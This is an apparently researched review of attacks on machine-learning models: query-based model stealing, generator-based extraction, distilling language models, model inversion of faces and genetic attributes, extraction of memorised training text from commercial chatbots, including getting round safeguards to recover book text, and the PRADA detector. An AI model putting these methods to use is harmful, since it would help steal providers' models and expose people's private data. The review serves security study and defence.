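The two teams disagree somewhat on how much returning scores helps in training a copy. In the experiment with 256 object categories, returning only the top label reduced the copy's performance by 16% to 24%. Juuti and colleagues found that scores improved agreement by no more than 3 points on digits and signs. The number of labels may explain the difference, since a list of 256 scores adds much more information to the top label than a list of 10.

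Orekondy and colleagues also copied a real commercial service that reports facial characteristics. They had to query it with pictures of faces, because it returned nothing for other images. For about $30 in query fees, they obtained a copy with 76% to 82% of the service's performance. They had no access to the provider's test data, so they built test sets from the service's own answers on about 5,000 images, which they screened by hand. These percentages are therefore closer to a measure of fidelity than of accuracy.

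### Inputs from a generator

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) first measured the effect of using borrowed images that are a bad match. Their target model sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories with 95.5% accuracy.

| Images used as queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other things | 93.5% |
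| Street photographs of house numbers | 66.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.2% |

A rival who wants to copy a model built on rare data could be stuck near the bottom of this table. The team's solution was to train a second network, a generator, which turns random numbers $z$ into images. The generator $G$ and the copy $S$ play a game around the target $T$:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[d\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\Big],$$

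where $d$ measures how far apart two answers are. Training pushes the generator towards images on which the copy and the target disagree, and pushes the copy towards the target's answers on those images. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new disagreements. The images need not look like anything.

Improving the generator also takes queries. The attacker can't see inside the target, so they can learn how changing an image affects the target's answer only by submitting the changed image. In Truong and colleagues' main set-up, about 71% of the queries trained the copy and the rest helped adjust the generator.

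Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to copy a classifier of house numbers, and the copy reached 95.2% accuracy against the target's 96.2%. For CIFAR-10 they needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1%, and 10 million more added only 1.8 points. House numbers are an easy case, since even random noise produced a copy with over 84% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues had found noise useless, but they had only labels and a few thousand queries. Truong and colleagues did not count the queries they spent tuning the attack, so the real budgets were larger than reported, and they warn that the results seem sensitive to tuning.

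That sensitivity may explain a failed replication. *MAZE* (2020), which used a similar generator, reported 95% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 30 million queries. Truong and colleagues asked for the code, did not get it, and reached only 48% with their own version and 20 million queries. One reported query budget for this kind of attack is therefore not very reliable evidence of how many queries another attacker would need.

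Both attacks used scores, but Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, trained a copy from labels alone. They adjusted the generator using the copy, whose inner workings the attacker can see, and queried the target only for labels. Their method took 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for an earlier label-only method. On a CIFAR-10 target with 95.6% accuracy, the copy reached 84.5% when the generator had started from only computer-drawn shapes, and 92.1% when it had started from photographs in 40 unrelated categories of CIFAR-100.

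Calling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 "unrelated" is a slight overstatement, because both come from the same larger collection of tiny images, and a generator trained on one learns the general look of the other. The advantage of photographs over drawn shapes was even greater on a target with 100 categories and 78.5% accuracy. The copy reached 72.8% with the help of CIFAR-10 photographs but only 43.6% with drawn shapes. Stealing a complicated classifier without any real images remained difficult.

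### The query budgets compared

The table gives the year of each paper's first version. Percentages are accuracy, with the target's own accuracy in brackets, unless marked otherwise.

| Experiment | Target | Source of inputs | Access | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Digits (MetaMind) | 100 drawn digits, then synthetic | Labels | 6,400 | 67.0% (95.0%) |
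| Juuti and colleagues, 2018 | Digits | 100 real images, then synthetic | Labels or scores | 102,400 | 97.9% agreement |
| Juuti and colleagues, 2018 | Traffic signs | 430 real images, then synthetic | Labels or scores | 110,880 | 62.5% agreement |
| Orekondy and colleagues, 2018 | 200 bird species | Public photographs | Scores | 60,000 | 68.0% (76.5%) |
| Orekondy and colleagues, 2018 | Eye disease, 5 grades | Public photographs | Scores | 60,000 | 47.7% (58.1%) |
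| Truong and colleagues, 2020 | House numbers | Generator | Scores | 2 million | 95.2% (96.2%) |
| Truong and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | Generator | Scores | 20 million | 88.1% (95.5%) |
| Sanyal and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | Generator, started on drawn shapes | Labels | 8 million | 84.5% (95.6%) |
| Sanyal and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | Generator, started on photographs | Labels | 8 million | 92.1% (95.6%) |
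| Sanyal and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-100 | Generator, started on photographs | Labels | 10 million | 72.8% (78.5%) |

An attacker without suitable images needs roughly a hundred times as many queries as Orekondy and colleagues used. They put the price of commercial image recognition at $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The target in that experiment had learned from 50,000 labelled pictures, which means the attacker used 400 queries per training picture. For a task this simple, paying people to label photographs would be cheaper. The attack makes more economic sense if the training data cannot be bought, but then the task may well be harder too and require more queries.

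Later work on generators has focused on getting more out of each query and making training more stable. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with around 2 million queries. On CIFAR-100, its method was more than twice as accurate after 10 million queries as Truong and colleagues' older method was after 30 million. However, these attacks still need millions of queries and are still tested on models trained on the small datasets used in 2020.

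Researchers still evaluate the older attack designs. In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Knockoff Nets as a strong baseline when the borrowed images resemble the target's training data. They rate copies built from a few samples as much less accurate than copies from other attacks, because those few-sample attacks are meant to produce adversarial examples.

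Text classifiers seem to be easier to copy. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), random queries can be enough to copy services built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and many developers adapted to their own tasks. As with Knockoff Nets, starting from a public pre-trained model helps, because the copy already handles language well when the attack begins. The survey also lists an attack that copied a recommendation system using synthetic queries.

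### Small targets and convenient data

Most of these targets are small by commercial standards. The classifiers that Orekondy and colleagues copied in their main experiments have about 21 million parameters each, and the digit and sign images are about 30 pixels across. Nobody can infer from these results how many queries a large commercial system would withstand. The face service is a useful exception, but it is only one service, and the copy was noticeably worse than the original.

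The attackers in these experiments also often have better data than a real rival would. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) splits each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing. This split is sensible for studying other questions about stolen models, but it gives the attacker inputs from the same source as the target's training data. For the heart-risk model, that would mean records from the same hospitals.

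Knowing the target's architecture matters less for fidelity if the attacker picks a large enough network. Juuti and colleagues tried every combination of five digit-recognition models of increasing complexity as target and copy. Copies at least as complex as the target generally did well. Simpler ones did clearly worse, and in some cases further queries reduced their agreement with the target. Matching the target's architecture was much more important for making adversarial examples, where 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs did worse than the matched ones.

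Researchers also have an advantage over real attackers because they can check a copy against a labelled test set and report the best result. A real attacker with little data has no such test set, and may struggle to tell a good copy from a bad one or to know when to stop paying for queries. No one tried to stop the experimental attacks while they were running, although PRADA's detector, tested afterwards on recorded queries, flagged most of the attacks that generate inputs from a few samples.

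### Language models: style and ability

Researchers have disagreed about whether a copy trained on a language model's replies gains the target's abilities or only its style.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the copies did less well on tests with checkable answers. On factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training and 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The copies had learned to write fluent, confident, well-organised replies, and the raters often missed the factual errors in them.

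In the same paper, training the model on ChatGPT's answers to questions of this type raised its score to 27%, which closed most of the gap. So imitation could transfer a narrow skill even in 2023. But the attempt to acquire ChatGPT's general ability from a limited sample of conversations failed, and the team concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation data.

*DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave stronger evidence that ability transfers. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning examples. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students,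 compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, without any of R1's traces, and it solved 47.0%. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two smaller models is nearly eight problems.

These findings are compatible. A reasoning trace shows how to reach an answer, while an ordinary chat reply may show only the answer and a way of phrasing it. Mathematics is also a fairly narrow skill, the kind Gudibande and colleagues had managed to transfer, and the open models of 2025 started with far more mathematical knowledge. How much each factor contributed is unclear, because the student models, the teachers and the tests all differed between the two papers.

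The DeepSeek experiment is limited as evidence about stealing because the company owned the teacher. It could read every trace in full, generate as many as it liked and discard those with wrong answers. An outsider might face a query limit, and might not see the traces at all, since many providers now hide or summarise them. However, the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek kept are only a twenty-fifth of the number of queries that Truong and colleagues used to copy a ten-category image classifier. A single trace can run to thousands of tokens, so far fewer queries can be enough.

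## Laboratory experiments on reconstructing training inputs

Experiments on model inversion have recovered missing attributes of known people, typical members of a class, and actual training records. The best-known early experiments, on drug doses, survey answers and photographs of faces, recovered attributes and typical class members. The clearest evidence that outsiders can recover actual training records comes from experiments on language models.

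### A patient's genes from a drug dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but one patient may need ten times as much as another. Too little leaves a risk of stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Genes explain part of the difference in dose, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9.

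Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, the study that gave model inversion its name, ran such a model in reverse. Their attacker knows a patient's background and the dose that turned out to suit her, and wants to know her genotype. The attacker gets the model's prediction for each possible genotype $g$ and gives that genotype the weight

$$p(g)\cdot \pi\big(y,\, f(g)\big).$$

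Here $p(g)$ is the share of people who have the genotype, $f(g)$ is the dose the model predicts for it, and $\pi$ is the probability that a patient's real dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(g)$. The attacker's best guess is the genotype with the largest weight. Medical studies often publish both these genotype frequencies and the model's typical error.

Suppose 30% of patients carry a variant that lowers the dose they need. For one woman, the model predicts 20 mg a week if she has the variant and 35 mg if she doesn't. She takes 22 mg. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg, so the relative likelihood of an error of $e$ mg is $\exp(-e^2/128)$.

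| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Error | Likelihood of the error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the variant | 0.30 | 20 mg | 2 mg | 0.969 | 0.291 |
| Without it | 0.70 | 35 mg | 13 mg | 0.267 | 0.187 |

The probability that she has the variant is 0.291 / (0.291 + 0.187), or 61%, up from 30%. With a standard deviation of 20 mg, it would have risen only to about 35%. A more accurate model therefore reveals more, which is a problem because doctors want an accurate model.

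The model in the experiment was trained on data from 2,644 patients. The attack guessed a patient's VKORC1 type correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common type. A model built specifically to predict the type was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-built model improved on the 75% accuracy of always guessing the most common type.

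### Answers to a survey

A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, applied the same calculation to decision trees that BigML's customers published. One tree was trained on the survey on how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on a large US social survey that asked whether respondents had watched X-rated films in the past year. The attacker knows most of a respondent's other answers and wants to infer the answer to the sensitive question. Trying every possibility took four queries per person for the steak survey, because two yes-or-no answers were missing, and two for the social survey.

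The researchers also tested an attacker who could download the tree, including the number of respondents who had followed each path. In the table, precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that were correct, and recall is the share of all "yes" respondents that the attacker found.

| Attacker's access | Infidelity: precision | Infidelity: recall | X-rated films: precision | X-rated films: recall |
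|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Downloaded tree | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |

For the steak survey, the percentages for queries alone correspond to 14 people identified as unfaithful, 12 of them correctly. In total, 57 people had admitted infidelity. Overall accuracy was 85.8%, only slightly above the 82.9% from guessing "no" every time, so it obscures the exposure of those 12 people. On the social survey, queries alone produced mostly false accusations and correctly identified almost nobody.

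The researchers then trained new trees on half of the respondents. The attacks were far more precise for people in that half than for the others, by as much as 70 percentage points. This makes sense for the steak survey, because a tree that divides a few hundred respondents among about 200 paths must have many paths that describe only one or two people.

### The statistical inference objection

The warfarin attack, by contrast, worked almost as well on patients who were not in the training data. Its accuracy on VKORC1 was only about 3 percentage points lower for them, while the attack beat guessing by up to 22 points. Most of what the attacker learned therefore came from the biological fact that people with certain variants need less warfarin. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, a formal privacy standard, objected in a 2016 essay to treating such inferences as privacy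 breaches. Medical research aims to find general facts of this kind, and they apply to people who never took part. Experts in the field made the same point in a 2021 dispute over US census data, in a reply titled *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, built this objection into a definition. They measure an attacker's advantage as

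$$\Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{person in the training data}] - \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{person from the general population}].$$

Suppose that in the warfarin example the two genotypes are equally common and their predicted doses are 15 mg apart. The attacker picks the genotype whose prediction is closer to the real dose, and is wrong only if the model's error exceeds 7.5 mg in the wrong direction. If the error has a standard deviation of 8 mg for patients in the training data and 10 mg for everyone else, the attacker is right for 82.6% of training patients and 77.3% of the others. For training patients, that is almost 33 percentage points better than a coin toss. Yeom and colleagues would count only the 5-point difference between the two groups.

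Under this definition, the leak comes from overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data. If the errors are equally large on both, the attacker's advantage is zero. The advantage also shrinks towards zero when the attribute has a very large effect on the prediction, because the attacker then guesses right for nearly everyone.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks with imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling in missing values from known ones. Their imputer had some records from the same population but no access to the model. In one test, on Texas hospital records, the attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a list of 10,000. The table shows how many of the 100 were Hispanic.

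| Records the attacker starts with | Imputation, no model | Model through queries | Model with full access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained nothing by querying the model. Queries helped an attacker with 50 records a little, but only 33% of the patients that attacker picked out as Hispanic were Hispanic. Picking at random would have done almost as well, since about 28% of all the patients were Hispanic. Full access to the weights helped an attacker with little data far more than queries did. Jayaraman and Evans also re-tested the attack by Mehnaz and colleagues that uses confidence scores. In three of four tests, it did worse than always guessing the most common value.

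Removing patients' records from the training data often did not protect them. Jayaraman and Evans found an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed but the attack with full access identified. When they removed these patients' records and retrained the model, the attack still identified about 23 of them. The model had evidently learned a pattern that other patients' records also contained.

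Jayaraman and Evans nonetheless take the risk seriously. They cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argued that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it allows a more accurate guess about a person, whether or not their record was in the training data. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) adds that the comparison with imputation often assumes an unrealistically well-informed imputer. If the imputer's records come from a somewhat different population, as they might in practice, imputation can do much worse than an attack on the model for the most vulnerable groups.

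Each measure is useful for a different decision. Someone deciding whether to contribute a record should look at the difference that Yeom and colleagues measure, since the rest of the risk remains whether or not they contribute. A provider deciding whether to open an interface should consider everything an attacker could learn from it that they couldn't work out from data already available. By that test, the evidence for harm through queries alone is fairly weak, except when a model has stored individual answers, as the decision tree trained on the steak survey apparently had.

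### Faces from a name

In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked face-recognition models. The attacker starts with only a name that the model can return, and searches for an image $x$ that makes the cost

$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

as small as possible, where $f_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the model's score for that name. The search begins with a blank image. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how the score would respond if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat.

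The models were trained to recognise 40 people from seven black-and-white photographs of each. The researchers showed paid online workers each reconstruction alongside five photographs and asked which one, if any, showed the same person. For the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, workers answered correctly 75% of the time. When the person was among the five, they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time, and the most skilled workers did so nearly 95% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Two more complex networks produced fainter or blurrier faces, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

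These reconstructions resemble individuals because each class contained only one person, photographed under fairly similar conditions. The line-up was also easy, since a worker could choose correctly from the shape of a beard or a pair of glasses, so the results don't show that a stranger could recognise the person in the street.

Without the weights, an attacker has to measure each pixel's effect by querying the model, which takes about two queries per pixel. The images had 10,304 pixels, so each adjustment to the image took roughly 20,600 queries. The simplest model needed only five or six adjustments, or about 115,000 queries, and the faces looked identical to those made with the weights. The more complex networks needed 3,000 to 5,000 adjustments. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that one face would take 50 to 80 days, which by their figures means roughly 64 to 97 million queries.

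### Searching among realistic faces

The search can go wrong when the network is complicated, because many images that score highly don't look like faces. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, avoided this by restricting the search to realistic images. They trained a generator $G$ on public photographs of other people, then searched for generator inputs $z$ that gave a high value of $f_{\text{name}}(G(z))$, instead of adjusting the pixels directly. Their attacker had full access to the target model's weights.

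Later attacks combined generators with ordinary query access. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a version of an attack called MIRROR that uses confidence scores to guide a genetic search, which keeps the best candidates and varies them to make new ones. MIRROR uses StyleGAN, a generator whose faces depend on 512 numbers. Measuring the effect of each number with two queries, as the 2015 attack did for pixels, would take about 1,000 queries per adjustment instead of 20,600. A good generator can therefore reduce the number of queries as well as improve the pictures.

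Attackers can also reconstruct training inputs without scores, using only labels. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), Kahla and colleagues showed that an attacker can make small changes to an image, note which ones change the label, and use this to estimate where to search next. As with model stealing, an attacker who sees only labels can normally expect to need more queries.

Recent work has made the reconstructed images more realistic. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. On unprotected face systems, the paper's new attack, PIPE, scored 17.8, compared with 58.4 for the attack by Zhang and colleagues and 46.4 for a successor. The comparison slightly favours PIPE, because the researchers had to add a classification layer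 to the face system before they could run the two older attacks. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) replaces the generator with a simpler search through weighted combinations of standard face patterns, using only the system's outputs.

### Resemblance or agreement between classifiers

A low Fréchet distance means that the images look like photographs of faces, but a generator that produced realistic portraits of the wrong people would also score well. The skin, hair and background may all come from the public photographs used to train the generator, so a convincing picture can easily make it seem that the target model leaked more than it did.

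To check whether reconstructions show the intended person, researchers commonly train a second classifier on the same people and count how many reconstructions it assigns to that person. This test is quick and repeatable, but it measures whether two classifiers give the same answer, and both can give an answer that no human would. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools another, as in the MetaMind experiment, even though a person would still identify it correctly. An inversion attack searches for whatever raises one classifier's score, so it may well find patterns that also raise the second classifier's score but have little to do with anyone's face.

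High scores from a second classifier therefore suggest resemblance but do not prove it. Human comparisons like those from 2015 are better evidence, especially if the line-up contains people who look alike. Comparing each reconstruction with the generator's closest faces from before the attack would also help show how much the target model had added.

### Copying the model before inverting it

Tramèr and colleagues reduced the number of queries twentyfold by copying the 40-person face model and then searching on the copy. The reduction is so large because a simple model contains less information than repeated searches use. The simplest face model has 40 × 10,305, or about 412,000, unknown numbers. Each answer contains 40 scores and so supplies 40 equations, so in principle about 10,300 answers are enough to copy the whole model. The 2015 attack needs twice that many queries for one adjustment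 to one face. A copy also works for all 40 people, while an attacker who searches through the interface has to start again for each name.

With a large network, an attacker would normally have to invert an approximate copy. If the copy is poor, a face that scores highly on it may not score highly on the original. But inverting copies has worked even when the target returned only labels. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* describes an attack called LOKT, which trains several copies on the target's labels and then inverts them with full access to their weights.

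### Training text, word for word

Language models can expose training data more directly, by reproducing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage extractably memorised if an attacker who doesn't have the training data can get the model to output it exactly. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose this length by comparing the training data with news articles published after it was collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that.

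The researchers began with open models, whose training data they could search. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the models' output was memorised text, and larger models generally produced more of it. ChatGPT seemed much safer because, in normal use, only 0.02% of its output matched passages in a nine-terabyte collection of web text the team had assembled to stand in for its secret training data.

The team then found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual chat style, which raised the rate about 150-fold. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in query fees, or about two cents per passage. The passages included news, computer code, poems and the contact details of real people, and the longest had over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

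These numbers leave out some of the leaked text, because the nine terabytes did not include everything that OpenAI had used. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, while their own collection had matched only 70. They estimated that a richer attacker could recover about a gigabyte of text. This estimate is much less certain than the figure of 10,000 passages, because they assumed that ChatGPT would follow the same curve as a smaller open model over far more queries.

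A further test suggests that chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorised, and it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. A company that tested ChatGPT by asking for such completions would have wrongly concluded that it had memorised very little.

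### How much models memorise

A model may complete a stock phrase correctly without having memorised the source. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how often a model reproduces its training text with how often it reproduces similar text that it has never seen. In the paper's test on 10-token endings of Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent successes at this length were therefore good predictions rather than memorisation. Good prediction is much less likely to explain the 50-token matches that Nasr and colleagues counted.

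Requiring exact matches can also miss memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a book passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Larger models were generally at greater risk, and the risk also varied a good deal between books. The models had memorised much of *The Great Gatsby* but hardly any of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

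Repetition in the training data explains some of these differences. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave open models the start of a training document and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens. Comma did so 0.9% of the time for passages that occurred once in its training data, and 48.5% of the time for passages that occurred at least ten times, though the second group had only 26 passages. For OLMo 3, the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates of the total ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

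A private record that appears once is therefore much less exposed than a famous novel. But in a training set of trillions of tokens, even a rate of 0.2% would amount to a lot of text, if an attacker could find the right place to start.

### Extraction from newer commercial models

Nasr and colleagues' 2023 attack worked on one version of ChatGPT, and they knew of no other production model that it affected. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports two new attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. Companies may also expose training data by letting customers train a model further on the customers' own data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers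 used such training to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

The longest extracts so far are from books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows the largest share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that the researchers extracted from each model in long, nearly exact passages.

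| Model | Share of the book | Did the team have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude before it complied, and it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so they warn against treating the table as a ranking. They also chose books that, according to an earlier study, an open model had heavily memorised. Even so, most of their experiments with 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

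Anyone can buy a Harry Potter book, so these results matter more for copyright than for privacy. A German court has ruled that both the text memorised inside a model and the text a user extracts from it can be infringing copies, though the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published. They had told the four companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of the 90 days, the method still worked on some of the systems.

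## How PRADA detects stealing from the pattern of queries

PRADA, which came out in 2018 and appeared at a security conference in 2019, measures the distances between a client's queries and raises an alarm when they stop looking natural. A provider would have little reason to refuse any single query from an attacker who generates images from a few real digits, because the images mostly still look like digits. But Juuti and colleagues noticed that the spacing of such queries is unusual. An ordinary client's images vary in how close they are to earlier ones, while an attacker who makes each new image by changing an old one by a fixed amount sends many that lie about the same distance from an earlier one.

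PRADA compares a client's queries only with the same client's earlier queries, so the provider doesn't have to describe in advance what a normal input looks like. Some other detectors check whether each input resembles the training data, and could flag a clinic because its patients are older than those in the training data. Like PRADA, an earlier detector for decision trees tracked each client over time. It measured how much of the range of possible inputs the client's queries had covered, but Juuti and colleagues objected that a legitimate client may cover a lot of it too. Counting queries has a similar drawback, since a busy customer may send as many as an attacker.

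### Why ordinary distances should form a bell curve

PRADA needs a measure of how different two inputs are. For images, Juuti and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which treats the images $x$ and $y$ as lists of pixel values $x_k$ and $y_k$:

$$\text{dist}(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2}.$$

Each pixel adds a little to the sum, and a sum of many small, independent contributions tends to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This is why the distance between two random points in a many-dimensional box is nearly normal. Juuti and colleagues therefore expected the distances between an ordinary client's queries to be nearly normal too.

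This argument is plausible but doesn't prove that the distances will follow a bell curve. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, and PRADA records the distance from each query to the nearest of many earlier ones, which has a different distribution from the distance between two random points. The approximation is also poor for inputs with only a few numbers. For example, when points are chosen at random on a line segment, the shortest distances between them are the most common. Each provider has to check whether the distances in ordinary traffic on its own service follow a bell curve.

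### From a query to an alarm

For each client, PRADA keeps a list $D$ of distances. For each class $c$ that the model can return, it also keeps a set $G_c$ of the client's past queries and a cut-off $T_c$. When the client submits an input $x$, PRADA does the following:

1. It looks up the class $c$ that the model predicts for $x$. If $G_c$ is still empty, PRADA stores $x$ there, sets $T_c$ to zero and records no distance in $D$.
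2. Otherwise it measures the distance from $x$ to every query in $G_c$ and adds the smallest one, $d_{\min}$, to $D$.
3. If $d_{\min}$ is greater than $T_c$, PRADA also stores $x$ in $G_c$. It then resets $T_c$ to the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances at which the stored queries entered $G_c$, unless this would lower $T_c$. (The very first query counts as a distance of zero.)
4. Once $D$ contains more than 100 distances, PRADA removes outliers, meaning distances more than three standard deviations from the mean. The result is a shorter list, $D'$.
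5. It calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W(D')$ and raises an alarm if this is below a threshold $\delta$.

So PRADA records nearly every distance but stores only queries that are reasonably far from the ones it already has. If the stored queries in a class were at an average distance of 10 when PRADA added them, with a standard deviation of 2, the cut-off is 8. PRADA would store a new query at a distance of 9 but not one at a distance of 3, though it would add both distances to $D$. A client who sends hundreds of slight variations on one image therefore takes up little memory, but every variation adds a small distance to $D$.

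The Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which two statisticians introduced in 1965, measures how closely a sample fits a bell curve. For $n$ distances $d_1, \dots, d_n$ with mean $\bar d$,

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

where $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance. The constants $a_i$ come from the positions where the smallest, second-smallest and later values of a normal sample would be expected to fall. The denominator measures how spread out the distances are. The numerator measures the same thing in a way that is only accurate if the distances are normal, so $W$ is close to 1 for a bell-shaped sample and lower for other shapes.

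Here are two invented lists of eight distances, sorted by size. (PRADA itself would wait for more than 100.)

| Client | Distances | Numerator | Denominator | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2, 8.3, 9.1, 9.7, 10.3, 10.9, 11.7, 12.8 | 23.16 | 23.26 | 0.996 |
| Attacker | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 9.0, 11.0 | 46.48 | 75.52 | 0.616 |

The attacker's two large distances come from real images sent at the start, and the six around 3 come from synthetic images, each a fixed step away from an earlier one. $W$ depends only on the shape of the distribution, not on how small the distances are, so doubling every distance in a list or adding 5 to each leaves $W$ unchanged.

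Juuti and colleagues also tried two other tests of normality, and chose this one because it separated ordinary clients from attackers most clearly. PRADA compares $W$ directly with a fixed $\delta$, whereas a statistician would normally convert $W$ into a probability and reject normality if the probability was very small. With thousands of queries, the usual method would flag almost every client, since no real traffic is exactly normal and a large sample reveals even trivial deviations. To choose $\delta$, the provider runs the system for a while on traffic it trusts and picks the highest value that causes no false alarms.

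### Tests on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on queries recorded during their earlier attacks on two of their own networks, a digit classifier and a traffic sign classifier. They replayed the queries one at a time and noted when PRADA raised an alarm. The table covers the older attacks by Tramèr and colleagues and by Papernot and colleagues, and one of the new attacks.

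| Target and threshold | False alarm rate | Tramèr and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, $\delta = 0.96$ | 0.0% | 5,560 queries | 120 | 130 |
| Digits, $\delta = 0.95$ | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 |
| Signs, $\delta = 0.90$ | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | 500 |
| Signs, $\delta = 0.87$ | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | 540 |

PRADA raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched from real images to another kind of query. The attacks by Papernot and colleagues and the new attack began with 100 real digits or 430 real signs, and PRADA flagged them 0 to 110 queries after the switch.

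The attack by Tramèr and colleagues took much longer to detect because it opens with 5,000 images of random pixels. The distances between random points fit the bell curve that PRADA expects, so these queries raise no alarm. The attack then searches along lines between the points for places where the label changes. These queries are separated by small, regular distances, and PRADA detected the attack within 20 of them for signs and 560 for digits. Juuti and colleagues were not worried by the delay because the attack hardly works on networks of this size. They estimated that it would need far more than 500,000 queries to succeed.

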